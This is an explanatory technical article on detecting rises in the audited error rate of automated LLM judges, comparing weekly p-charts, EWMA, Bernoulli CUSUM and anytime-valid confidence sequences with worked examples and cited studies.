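# Monitoring the audited error rate of automated judges over time

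## The audit stream and the problem of repeated looks

An automated judge is a model, now usually a large language model, that grades work in place of a person. It reads a customer-service reply, a software patch or a summary and returns a verdict such as pass or fail. Organisations use judges because there is far more output than people can read. Judges make mistakes, so many organisations have experts audit a random sample of the verdicts. Each audit yields 1 if the expert overturns the verdict and 0 otherwise, and the share of ones is the audited error rate. If the experts are right and the sample is random, this rate estimates how often the judge errs on all the work, including the items that no person reads.

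A judge's error rate can change over time. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists ways in which a deployed language-model system can shift after release: providers update the model, users send different prompts, the documents the system draws on change, and some people start to misuse it. Xie treats detecting such shifts as online change-point detection, a branch of statistics that goes back to E. S. Page's 1954 paper on continuous inspection. Audits arrive in a stream, and after each batch somebody has to decide whether the judge has become worse or a high error rate in that batch is due to chance.

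Netflix runs a stream of roughly this kind. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that check the short texts telling members why the service recommends a title. During a five-week test, the system produced hundreds of thousands of these texts a week, and human raters re-checked about 300, or one in several hundred. At least three raters labelled each re-checked text, and the majority decided. The judge stayed within its permitted band in every weekly sample, so the test did not show how the alarm would perform on a real failure.

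Kong and colleagues took fixed proportions from texts that went out at once, texts that went out after revision and texts that the system dropped, and they oversampled newly added titles, where they expected trouble first. The raw share of overturned verdicts would therefore give new titles too much weight. A standard correction is to fix each item's chance of selection in advance and weight each audited item by the inverse of that chance, which makes the estimate unbiased. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) uses a more refined form of this correction.

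Even live evidence as limited as Netflix's is rare. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled one, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. Most of the evidence on false alarms therefore comes from theory and simulation.

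### A worked example

Suppose a team audits 200 verdicts a week, chosen purely at random. The baseline error rate is 4%, the judge's rate during an initial period that the team accepted as satisfactory. The team sets a tolerated rate of 5% and wants an alarm if the judge's error rate rises above it. After ten weeks, or 2,000 audits, the true error rate jumps to 8%.

The moment of the jump is the change point. An alarm is a false alarm if it sounds before the change point or if the rate under test has not passed its limit. The detection delay is the number of audits between the change point and the alarm. A team can also count the delay in tasks, which shows how much work went out while the judge had the higher error rate.

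The gap between 4% and 5% is deliberate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) argue for such a margin in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, on the grounds that incoming data shift constantly, many shifts do little harm, and raising an alarm at each one causes needless delay and expense.

With 200 audits a week, the team should expect 8 errors in a normal week, 10 at the tolerated rate, and 16 after the jump. Chance alone typically moves the weekly count by about three in either direction. Even if the judge's true error rate is still 4%, about one week in ten will have 12 or more errors, a measured rate of at least 6%. The three expected counts are close together compared with the noise in a single week's count.

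### Two causes, one alarm

The audited error rate can rise because the judge has changed. Many judges run on an outside provider's servers, and the provider may replace the model without notice. A colleague may also edit the judge's instructions. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, re-scored two collections of about 1,500 items each to see how large such effects are. Replacing one Gemini model with another raised the average score on some criteria by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving the original model stricter instructions lowered some averages by up to 0.23. The items were the same throughout, so the whole difference came from the judge.

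The rate can also rise without any change in the judge if the task mix changes, because judges make more errors on some kinds of work than on others. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, of three judges that graded the recorded steps of web-browsing agents. The judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the successful attempts in the shortest third of the recordings, but between 18% and 48% in the longest third. The analysis does not show that length itself is the cause, but the effect matters for monitoring either way, because the overall error rate rises if long recordings become more common.

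A calculation with the team's numbers shows why the two causes are so hard to separate. Suppose the judge errs on 2% of short tasks and 12% of long ones, and one task in five is long. The overall error rate is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. If the share of long tasks grows to three in five, the same judge's overall rate becomes 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 12% = 8%. If the mix instead stays the same and an update doubles the judge's error rate on both kinds of task, to 4% and 24%, the overall rate is also 8%. In both cases each audit has an 8% chance of coming up 1, so no test on the stream of zeros and ones can tell the two causes apart.

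The work being judged can also change while the type of task stays the same. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) held several judges fixed and had them grade software patches from dozens of coding agents working on the same set of problems. The judges were more likely to accept a patch that failed its tests when it came from a more capable agent, even after Li adjusted for task difficulty. A follow-up with eight configurations of another coding system found the same pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between capability and false acceptance. Both findings are observational and concern the same 250 problems, but they suggest that a judge's error rate can rise when a team upgrades the agent being graded, even if the judge and the tasks stay the same.

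The remedy depends on the cause. If the judge changed, the team can restore the old version or correct the judge's instructions. If the task mix changed, for example toward longer tasks, restoring the old judge won't help, and the team needs to send the difficult kinds of work to people or use a judge that can handle them. To find out which changed, the team needs evidence from outside the audit stream, or at least audits sorted by task type.

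### What repeated looks do to a test

Suppose the team tests each week's audits separately, wants an alarm if the error rate has risen above 5%, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm per test. With 200 audits, the binomial distribution gives an alarm threshold of 16 errors. A judge whose true error rate is exactly 5% reaches that threshold in about 4.4% of weeks, so the procedure is sound as a single test.

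But the team runs 52 tests a year. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a page in the guide to a Python library for evaluating AI systems, gives the probability of at least one false alarm after t tests as 1 − (1 − α)^t, where α is the false-alarm probability of each test. With α at 5% and t at 52, that comes to 93%. The formula assumes that the tests are independent, which holds here because each week's test uses new audits.

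The 93% applies to a judge right at the limit. A judge that stays at the 4% baseline reaches 16 errors in only about 0.7% of weeks, but over a year that still adds up to a 31% chance of a false alarm. A wider margin doesn't solve the problem permanently either. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* reports 250 simulated streams in which the true rate stayed at 30%, five points under the threshold. Computing a new interval after each batch still produced more false alarms than the 20% budget allowed before the 100 batches were over.

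Repeated looks remain a problem even if a team pools all its audits since the start instead of testing each week alone. Successive looks then share most of their data, so the simple formula no longer applies. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrate the problem in an appendix. They simulated streams of zeros and ones with a true rate of 60% and computed a textbook lower confidence bound on the rate, which is the sample average minus a multiple of its standard error. At an error level of 10%, this bound should exceed the true rate in no more than about one case in ten.

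When they fixed the sample size in advance and looked once, the bound kept to that level at sizes from 20 to 1,000. Then they followed 1,000 streams as each grew to 1,000 observations, and counted a stream as a failure from the first time the bound overshot. The failure rate soon passed 10%. The data and the formula were the same both times, but a running average fluctuates, and somebody who checks it continually and acts on the first alarming value will act when the average is most misleading. The true rate in this simulation is far from the team's 4%, but the mechanism does not depend on the rate.

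In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues recomputed ordinary intervals after every item in 200 streams of up to 3,000 items. The intervals contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the streams, compared with 99.5% for intervals designed for continual checking. Yitao Li simulated what he describes as the usual industry practice, a test on a rolling window of recent human-labelled items, repeated at each new observation. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanging streams in one collection and 67% in the other.

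### Splitting the budget, and what it costs

One fix is to split a single error budget across all the looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested two ways to do this. One gives the first look half of the budget and halves the share at each later look. The other shrinks the shares more slowly, in proportion to 1/i² for the i-th look. Under both schemes the shares never add up to more than the budget, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. However, splitting the budget reduces power, the ability to detect a real change. With a look after every 25 observations, the halving scheme's bounds did not tighten as data accumulated, because the shares shrank too fast for the added data to compensate. The slower scheme's bounds did tighten, but they remained looser than a bound designed for continuous monitoring. Splitting wastes part of the budget because it treats errors at different looks as if they never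 overlapped, when looks at pooled data overlap heavily.

For the team with 200 audits a week, the simplest split gives each of the 52 weeks an equal share of a 5% budget, or roughly 0.1%. This raises the alarm line from 16 errors to 22. The table shows the consequences of both lines and of one at 20 errors. The figures come from the binomial distribution and assume that the team judges each week on its own 200 audits.

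| Alarm when a week's errors reach | Chance of a false alarm within a year, true rate 5% | Chance of a false alarm within a year, true rate 4% | Average wait for an alarm after a rise to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 91% | 31% | 1.9 weeks |
| 20 | 13% | 0.9% | 5.6 weeks |
| 22 | 2.5% | 0.1% | 12.4 weeks |

Raising the line reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay. With the line at 22, the team can trust an alarm, but the judge will on average have been erring at twice its baseline rate for about three months. With the line at 16, the team learns of the change within about two weeks but also gets many false alarms. No choice of line removes this trade-off, but a method that also uses data from earlier weeks can improve it. Four weeks with 14 errors each are strong evidence that the error rate has risen above 5%, yet they would not trigger an alarm at any of the three lines in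 the table, because the rule looks at each week separately.

Methods that are safe under repeated looks also take longer to detect a real change. GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial with simulated data, supplements an automatic judge with 20 human reviews a week and sets the threshold at 30%. On a stream whose true rate stayed at 28%, separate weekly intervals raised false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, while a monitor designed for continual checking raised none. On a second stream, the true rate began to climb after week 15. The weekly intervals first raised an alarm in week 10, before the climb, and the monitor did so in week 38, by which time the simulated rate had reached about 55%. Each result comes from a single simulated stream, and some of the delay arises because the monitor averages over the whole history.

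There are four main ways to monitor the error rate over repeated audits. Control charts, the best known of which is CUSUM, add up evidence from one audit to the next and set the alarm line by the average run length, the expected number of audits before a false alarm. Confidence sequences replace the ordinary interval with a series of intervals that all hold at once, so a team can look as often as it likes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) develops a third approach, which combines a few human labels with many labels from a second automatic judge to shorten the detection delay. The fourth uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with fixed human labels that the judge re-scores at intervals, so only a change in the judge can move the result.

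## Control charts and CUSUM

Manufacturers faced the problem of repeated looks long before anyone used a language model as a judge. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) traces the standard solution to 1924, when Walter Shewhart turned a series of hypothesis tests into a chart for an AT&T production facility. A control chart plots a statistic from each batch of items against fixed limits to separate the chance variation in any stable process from variation with a specific cause that somebody can find and remove. For an automated judge, an unannounced model update is a specific cause, whereas twelve errors in a week are chance variation if the judge still errs on 4% of tasks.

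### Why accept some false alarms

A monitor that runs for years will probably raise an alarm at some point when nothing is wrong. Quality engineers decide how often they will accept a false alarm, investigate every alarm, and look for the chart that detects real changes fastest within that limit. They usually state the limit as an average run length (ARL). With an ARL of 10,000 audits, the team would investigate a false alarm about once every 50 weeks.

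One argument for this approach is that missing a real rise in the error rate can do more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm might take the team an afternoon of re-reading recent audits and checking whether the provider has changed the model. A missed rise from 4% to 8% doubles the number of wrong verdicts on all the work that nobody reads, and the harm grows every week. People also restart monitors, so a guarantee against false alarms over a monitor's whole life covers a period that may never come. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the current routine for clinical models as a cycle in which hospitals start a monitor, look for the root cause when it raises an alarm, correct the model or its data, and reset the monitor.

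The approach has worked at scale. The chemical company DuPont ran more than 100,000 CUSUM charts a day, according to *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM* by Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues. Nobody running that many charts can expect all of them to avoid false alarms. The argument is weaker where an alarm automatically takes the judge out of service, and Ramdas (2026) notes in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that a bound on the ARL permits an eventual false alarm with probability one.

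### The weekly p-chart

The p-chart is the simplest control chart for an error rate. It plots the share of errors in each batch around a centre line at the baseline, with limits conventionally set three standard errors either side. With the team's 4% baseline and 200 audits a week, the standard error of a weekly rate is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 200), or 1.39 percentage points. The upper limit is 4% + 3 × 1.39%, or about 8.2%. Sixteen errors in 200 audits is 8%, so the chart raises an alarm at 17 or more.

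Under the binomial distribution, a judge whose error rate stays at 4% makes 17 or more errors in 0.30% of weeks. That is more than twice the 0.13% that a normal curve gives for three standard errors, because the distribution of a small count has a longer upper tail. The team would wait 330 weeks on average for a false alarm, an ARL of about 66,000 audits, and would have a 15% chance of one within a year. If the error rate rises to 8%, the chart has a 43% chance of raising an alarm each week, and the average delay is 2.3 weeks, or about 460 audits.

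Smaller rises are much harder to catch. At a true rate of 6%, the chance of 17 or more errors in a week is only 9%, so the average delay is almost 11 weeks. Saccucci and colleagues say that the p-chart is not effective when the error rate is small.

### The initial period

These figures assume that the judge's normal error rate is 4%. In practice, the team must estimate it from the initial period, and every later limit depends on that estimate. Chang and Ghafariasl give a standard guideline of 100 to 125 observations for setting up a chart. That is far too few for rare errors. A sample of 125 audits would contain about five errors, and the standard error of the estimate would be 1.75 percentage points.

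Suppose the team sets the baseline from its first 200 audits of a judge whose true error rate is 4%. About one time in ten, the sample will contain four errors or fewer. With four, the baseline would be 2% and the upper limit just under 5%, so the judge would trigger an alarm in 28% of weeks even if its error rate had not changed. Also about one time in ten, the sample will contain 12 errors or more. With 12, the baseline would be 6% and the upper limit 11%. If the judge's error rate then rose to 8%, it would trigger an alarm in only 5% of weeks, and the first alarm would take about 20 weeks on average.

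With 2,000 audits, the standard error falls to 0.44 points. At 200 audits a week this takes ten weeks, so a team that wants to start sooner has to audit more each week at the beginning. *Head to Head Comparative Study of Control Charts*, which compares charts with estimated baselines, found that estimation error harms Shewhart charts, including the p-chart, more than it harms the two charts described next.

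### The exponentially weighted moving average

S. W. Roberts proposed the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) in 1959. It carries evidence forward by blending each new week's rate with the previous average:

Eₜ = λ · rₜ + (1 − λ) · Eₜ₋₁, starting from E₀ = 4%

Here rₜ is the audited error rate in week t and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.2, the current week has a weight of 20%, the week before 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. With λ at 1, the chart is the same as the p-chart. Smaller values give earlier weeks more weight, which helps detect small rises but slows the response to large ones.

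Averaging reduces the noise. The standard deviation of Eₜ settles at the weekly standard error times √(λ / (2 − λ)). For λ = 0.2, that is one third of 1.39 points, or 0.46 points. Setting the limit three standard deviations above the 4% baseline puts it at 5.4%. The run of weeks with 14 errors each, which no weekly alarm line could catch, would move the EWMA from 4% to 4.6%, then 5.1%, then 5.5%, triggering an alarm in the third week.

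### The Bernoulli CUSUM

A CUSUM also accumulates evidence, but it updates after each audit, and the data determine how many past audits count toward its current value. Page introduced the method in 1954. Reynolds and Stoumbos proposed the Bernoulli CUSUM, the version for individual zeros and ones, in 1999.

The team first specifies two error rates, the 4% baseline and the 8% rate it wants to detect. An error is twice as likely at 8% as at 4%, so its likelihood ratio is 2, which has a natural logarithm of 0.693. A correct verdict has probability 0.92 at the 8% rate and 0.96 at the baseline, so its ratio is 0.958, which has a logarithm of −0.043. Because the audits are independent, the ratio for a series of audits is the product of the individual ratios, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Each error therefore adds 0.693 to the evidence for a rise and each correct verdict subtracts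 0.043, so one error offsets about 16 correct verdicts.

If the team knew the change point, it would add up the evidence from there. Since it does not, the CUSUM takes the largest sum over all possible starting points, including a start after the latest audit, which gives zero. In their tutorial Wang and Xie (2022), *Sequential change-point detection*, show that this maximum needs no stored history:

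Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ), starting from S₀ = 0

where zₜ is 0.693 for an error and −0.043 for a correct verdict. The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ passes a threshold b.

Before the change, the sum drifts by 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.043 = −0.013 per audit on average, so it keeps returning to zero. After the rise to 8%, the drift is 0.08 × 0.693 − 0.92 × 0.043 = +0.016, and the sum climbs. The reset to zero is essential because, without it, the ten good weeks before the change would bring the sum to about −26, and it would take about 1,600 audits at the higher error rate to get back to zero.

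Wang and Xie prove that a threshold of b gives an ARL of at least eᵇ, so a threshold of 9.21, the natural logarithm of 10,000, guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000 audits. For large thresholds, the average delay is about b divided by the drift after the change. For the team, that is 9.21 / 0.0163, or about 565 audits, which take a little under three weeks.

### Why the real run length is much longer

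The proof divides the sum's path into cycles. A cycle starts at zero and ends when the sum either falls back to zero or passes the threshold, which raises an alarm. While nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio has an expected value of 1 at every step. A standard inequality then shows that the chance of a cycle ending in an alarm is at most e⁻ᵇ, here 1 in 10,000. Every cycle lasts at least one audit, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 audits.

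Both steps are very conservative. With the team's rates, the average cycle lasts 3.2 audits, because a cycle that begins with an error takes a long time to return to zero. The limit of 1 in 10,000 would be exact only if, after a real rise to 8%, every cycle ended in an alarm with the sum exactly at the threshold. After such a rise, only about one in 24 cycles would end in an alarm, since most begin with a correct verdict and stop there. The sum also usually jumps past the threshold. The true chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 300,000 per cycle. A refined formula from Wang and Xie, which accounts for cycle length and overshoot, gives the team an ARL of nearly a million audits, about a hundred times the guarantee.

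The gap is also large in a published example from Saccucci and colleagues, a chart with a baseline of 1% built to detect 2.5%. Its exact ARL is 29,249 items, but its threshold, about 4.89 on the logarithmic scale used here, guarantees an ARL of only about 130.

They calculate the exact figure with a method that Brook and Evans published in 1972. The first step is to round the two weights so that the sum moves on a grid. For the team, an error moves the sum up 16 steps and a correct verdict moves it down one. The next position then depends only on the current position and the next audit, which makes the sum a Markov chain. If L(s) is the expected number of audits until an alarm from position s, then

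L(s) = 1 + 0.96 · L(s − 1) + 0.04 · L(s + 16)

with L equal to zero at or above the threshold, and with the sum staying at zero when a correct verdict arrives there. There is one such equation for each position below the threshold, a little over 200 for the team, and a computer solves them together in an instant. Replacing 0.96 and 0.04 with other probabilities gives the average wait at any other error rate.

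The table gives the average number of audits until an alarm at four true error rates, one per column. The CUSUM figures are approximate solutions for a sum that starts at zero, and the p-chart figures come from the binomial distribution.

| Monitor | 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly p-chart, alarm at 17 errors | 66,000 | 8,400 | 2,100 | 460 |
| CUSUM, threshold 4.7 | 10,000 | 1,900 | 700 | 240 |
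| CUSUM, threshold 6.5 | 65,000 | 5,200 | 1,200 | 360 |
| CUSUM, threshold 9.21 | 990,000 | 18,000 | 2,200 | 520 |

A team that wants an actual ARL of 10,000 should therefore set the threshold near 4.7, which cuts the average delay to about 240 audits. Using the guarantee to set the threshold is still useful when nobody has done the exact calculation, but it more than doubles the delay. *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart* tabulates settings for 18 baselines from 0.1% to 4% and five sizes of increase, and these carry over to the Bernoulli CUSUM.

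The p-chart and the CUSUM with a threshold of 6.5 have almost the same ARL at the baseline, so their delays are comparable. The CUSUM detects the rise to 8% about a fifth sooner and the rise to 6% more than 40% sooner. The gain at 8% is modest because the team's batch size of 200 happens to suit a jump of that size. Reynolds and Stoumbos also found that the Bernoulli CUSUM detects changes substantially faster than a p-chart on grouped items.

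This sensitivity leads to false alarms, as the 5% column shows. The team tolerates an error rate of 5%, but at that rate the CUSUM with a threshold of 6.5 would raise an alarm after 26 weeks on average and the p-chart after 42. The same column shows the effect of underestimating the normal rate in the initial period. If the normal rate is really 5% and the team has estimated 4%, the ARL at a threshold of 9.21 drops from nearly a million audits to about 18,000.

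The solution is to replace the baseline with the tolerated rate in the likelihood ratio. When 8% is tested against 5%, each error adds 0.470 and each correct verdict subtracts 0.032. A threshold of 9.21 then guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000 for every true rate up to 5%. But the drift after the change halves to 0.008, and the approximate delay doubles to 1,140 audits. Much of the CUSUM's speed in the worked example comes from treating any departure from 4% as a fault.

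### Restarting after an alarm

The team's correction may not have worked, so Saccucci and colleagues recommend restarting the sum at half the threshold instead of at zero. With this "headstart", a judge that is still faulty triggers a second alarm quickly. On a very small chart, which raises an alarm at the second error within 61 items, a headstart of just under one error lowered the ARL from 321 items to 221 and nearly halved the delay for error rates above 10%. On larger charts, a small headstart barely lowers the ARL. In their 1% example, the ARL fell from 29,249 items to 29,149.

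Headstarts have also misled researchers. The geometric CUSUM, which counts the correct items between errors, is mathematically equivalent to the Bernoulli CUSUM, but its zero point corresponds to a small headstart. Researchers who started each chart at its own zero concluded in published comparisons that the geometric version was faster. Saccucci and colleagues show that the two give identical results when they start from matching positions, and they attribute part of the mistaken conclusion to faulty simulations. A fair comparison of two monitors' delays starts both from the same state.

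### What optimality means here

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that as the required ARL γ grows, no monitor can have a worst-case average delay much below ln γ / D, and that the CUSUM reaches this limit. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily two distributions can be told apart from data. For error rates of 8% against 4%, D equals the drift of 0.0163 per audit. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal for any given ARL, not only as it grows. No other monitor has a smaller delay under Lorden's definition, which takes the worst change point and the least helpful data before it.

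The formula supports the argument for tolerating some false alarms, but it also shows that a team can make them much rarer with little added delay. The delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, so an ARL ten times as long adds only about 141 audits of delay, less than a week's worth.

Both proofs assume that the observations are independent and that the rates before and after the change are known exactly. In practice, the rate after the change is never known exactly. Wang and Xie suggest using the smallest change worth detecting, and they describe variants that run several CUSUMs in parallel for different rates or estimate the new rate as data arrive. The CUSUM in the worked example still detects rises to other rates, as the table shows, but it is optimal only for a rise to 8%. Its drift is negative when the true rate is below about 5.8%, so it responds slowly to rises that stop below that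 level.

Wang and Xie treat the rate before the change as known because users usually have plenty of earlier data. That is often true of sensor readings but much less so of expert audits, where 200 observations take a week of work. The self-starting CUSUM, which D. M. Hawkins proposed in 1987, instead replaces the unknown baseline with a running estimate. According to Chang and Ghafariasl, the chart's performance stabilizes as the history grows.

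### A CUSUM for an unknown baseline

Feng and colleagues, from the University of California, San Francisco and the US Food and Drug Administration, developed this idea for models that predict a patient's risk. Monitoring these models involves two difficulties that also arise with judges. A model's normal performance at a new hospital is unknown, and the mix of cases keeps changing, partly because clinicians act on the predictions. Patients with a high predicted risk receive preventive treatment, so the predictions can be checked only in untreated patients, and which patients go untreated depends on how much clinicians trust the model.

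Their monitor tests whether the relation between predicted risk and actual outcome has changed. For each patient it computes a score, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the size of a possible change. When the only data are audit results, the score is the result (1 for an error, 0 for a correct verdict) minus the estimated baseline error rate. If the estimate is 4%, an error scores 0.96 and a correct verdict scores −0.04. The estimate used for each observation is based only on earlier data and is updated afterwards. For every possible change point, the monitor sums the scores from that point onward. It then takes the sum with the largest absolute value, so it responds to falls in the rate as well as rises.

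The limits change over time. After each batch, a computer simulates many streams without a change, using the latest baseline estimate, and discards those that crossed an earlier limit. It then sets the new limit so that a planned share of the simulated streams crosses it. The planned shares add up to a fixed total, such as 10%, by the end of a monitoring period of set length. Like the splitting schemes that Podkopaev and Ramdas tested, this method uses up the total gradually, but the simulation accounts for the overlap between successive looks, so none of the total is wasted. The method bounds the chance of a false alarm during that period rather than giving an ARL.

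In simulations with a 10% budget, the new CUSUM had more power than a Bayesian monitor and a reweighted CUSUM for both large and small changes. When clinicians relied heavily on the model, the new CUSUM did about as well as the Bayesian monitor, and the reweighted CUSUM detected nothing. An ordinary CUSUM on the overall misclassification rate raised far too many false alarms when clinicians' trust shifted, because the mix of untreated patients shifted too. Similarly, a change in the mix of tasks can trigger an alarm when the judge hasn't changed. The new CUSUM avoids this problem by comparing patients with similar predicted risk. It works for judges only if the team records features of the tasks, such as length, that explain why some are harder.

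Re-estimating the baseline reduces the problems caused by a short initial period but does not eliminate them. When Feng and colleagues simulated streams without any change, the false-alarm rate exceeded 10% if the initial data set was small and reached the target only as that data set grew. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only in the limit of a long initial period.

The group also replayed hospital records from a registry of 2,434 patients for a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019, used 200 later patients as the initial period, and began monitoring in mid-December 2019 with a 20% false-alarm budget. The alarm came in late 2020, and they offer three possible reasons: the department had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients'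 health. Nobody knows when the model's performance changed, so the replay cannot measure the detection delay, and with a 20% budget the alarm could also have been false. When they retrained the model continually and monitored it from October 2020, no alarm came.

Re-estimating the baseline also makes the monitor less sensitive after a real change, because new errors raise the estimate and each further error then counts for slightly less. The proof that the monitor eventually detects a change assumes that the average score stays away from zero for some time after it. According to the paper, this should hold while the estimate is still close to its old value. A gradual change gives the estimate more time to follow. In the simulations, gradual change lengthened the median detection delay for every method Feng and colleagues tried.

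## Confidence sequences and lifetime guarantees

A control chart with an ARL of 10,000 audits will eventually raise a false alarm. Other methods limit the lifetime false-alarm probability, which is the chance that a monitor ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs. These methods are "anytime-valid", meaning that the guarantee holds at every look, including unplanned ones.

### The case for a guarantee at every look

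Researchers often check their results while they are still collecting data. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) trace warnings about this practice back to the 1940s. Yet in a survey they cite of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. They also recount how a well-known "power posing" study's lead author disowned its conclusion, partly because her team had run about 25 subjects, then 10, 7 and 5, and had checked the effect along the way. Ramdas and colleagues conclude that statisticians should give researchers methods that remain valid when results are checked this way.

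Teams that audit a judge are tempted to behave the same way. A manager might open the dashboard after a customer complains, or someone might order 100 extra audits because last week's rate looked bad, then cancel the remaining 50 when the first 50 find no errors. The weekly p-chart assumes batches of a fixed size, and splitting an error budget requires a schedule of looks. A team will probably break such plans, but a guarantee that holds at every look doesn't depend on them.

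The anytime-valid approach also needs few assumptions about the data, whereas the CUSUM's exact run length depends on independent audits and a known error rate. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) develops bounds that hold at every sample size for scores within known limits, whatever their distribution. Ramdas and colleagues acknowledge that the added safety may reduce power.

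### A fair bet against the tolerated rate

The method tests the claim "the judge's error rate is at most 5%" by betting against it. Imagine a bettor who starts with one dollar. Before each audit she chooses a stake λ, and the result then multiplies her wealth by

1 + λ(X − 0.05)

where X is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict. To bet on a higher error rate, she picks a λ between 0 and 20. At 20, a single correct verdict would wipe her out.

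Suppose she chooses λ = 0.6. An error then multiplies her wealth by 1.57 and a correct verdict multiplies it by 0.97. If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.57 + 0.95 × 0.97 = 1, so the bet is fair. At 4% the average is 0.994 and she tends to lose. At 8% it is 1.018 and she tends to gain. She may change the stake before every audit based on all earlier results. If the claim is true, her expected wealth never exceeds the dollar she started with.

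Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if a bettor's wealth starts at 1, never becomes negative and cannot be expected to grow, the chance that it ever reaches k is at most 1/k. To see why, suppose she quits the first time her wealth reaches 20. Her expected wealth on quitting is still at most 1. If q is the chance that she ever reaches 20, her expected wealth is at least 20q, so q is at most 1/20. This bound holds for any number of audits.

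The monitor therefore raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20, which keeps its lifetime false-alarm probability to at most 5%. Statisticians call this kind of wealth an e-process, a running measure of evidence that has at most a 1-in-k chance of ever reaching k if the claim is true. The bound covers every look at the data, so the bettor does not need a separate error budget for each one.

The calculation uses only the mean of X, so the method also works if auditors give partial scores between 0 and 1. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, show that the guarantee holds even if an adversary sees each stake before choosing the distribution of the next observation, as long as that distribution's mean equals the claimed value. They also prove that every fair betting process for the mean of such scores has the form above for some choice of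 stakes, so the stakes are the only thing left to design.

### Choosing the stake

A larger stake is not always better. Since wealth is a product, the bettor wants the highest average growth of its logarithm. If the true error rate is p, the best stake against 5% is

λ = (p − 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.95)

For a rate of 8%, this gives a bet of 0.63. An error multiplies wealth by 1.6 (0.08/0.05), and a correct verdict multiplies it by 0.968 (0.92/0.95). The CUSUM that tests 8% against the tolerated rate of 5% uses the same likelihood ratios, so the logarithm of the bettor's wealth is that CUSUM's sum without the reset to zero.

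If the judge's error rate really is 8%, the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

0.08 × ln(0.08/0.05) + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.95) = 0.0081 per audit

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates, and no other stake makes wealth grow faster. Wealth reaches 20 dollars when its logarithm reaches 3.0, which takes about 370 audits, or a little less than two weeks. This assumes that betting starts at the change point, since a bettor who began ten weeks earlier would have lost nearly all her wealth by then. If the judge's error rate stays at the 4% baseline, a bettor using this stake has at most a 0.4% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, compared with the 5% limit at the tolerated rate.

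A moderate mistake in the stake adds a modest delay. With λ at 0.3 or 1.0, the delay rises from 370 audits to between 480 and 490. Above about 1.45, however, the bettor loses money in the long run even though the error rate is 8%, because the many small losses outweigh the gains. The bettor also loses money on average if the stake is designed for an error rate of 8% but the true rate is 6%. Even with the best stake for 6%, which is 0.21, the delay is about 3,000 audits, or 15 weeks.

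One solution is to split the starting dollar equally among three bets, with stakes aimed at 6%, 8% and 12%, and add up the results. The combined bet is still fair if the claim is true. In the worst case, one of the three bets has to multiply its share by 60 for the total to reach 20 dollars. If the rate is 8%, this adds at most about 136 audits to the delay. Ramdas and colleagues trace this "method of mixtures" back to Ville and to the statistician Herbert Robbins, who developed it around 1970.

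The other solution is to set the stake from earlier audits. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a rule whose stake shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t, with an adjustment for the variance of the scores so far. At the team's baseline, the rule gives a stake of about 0.42 at the 200th audit and 0.11 at the 2,000th. They designed it to produce narrow intervals, and it is slow to detect a late change. When the error rate is 8%, a stake of 0.11 makes wealth grow at 0.0029 per audit, little more than a third of the best growth rate.

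### From bets to a confidence sequence

Suppose that the bettor plays the same game against every possible error rate between 0% and 100%, using the same audits and starting with one dollar in each game. After every audit, the team keeps the set of rates against which she has less than 20 dollars. The game against the true rate is fair, so by Ville's inequality she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars in it. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that the true rate never leaves the set. This series of sets is called a confidence sequence.

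*Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes confidence sequences from ordinary intervals by whether "for all t" goes inside or outside the probability statement. An ordinary 95% interval has at least a 95% probability of containing the true rate at each t taken separately, while a 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% probability of containing it at every t simultaneously. Howard and colleagues prove that this second guarantee is equivalent to coverage at whatever time a person stops, even if they choose that time in hindsight.

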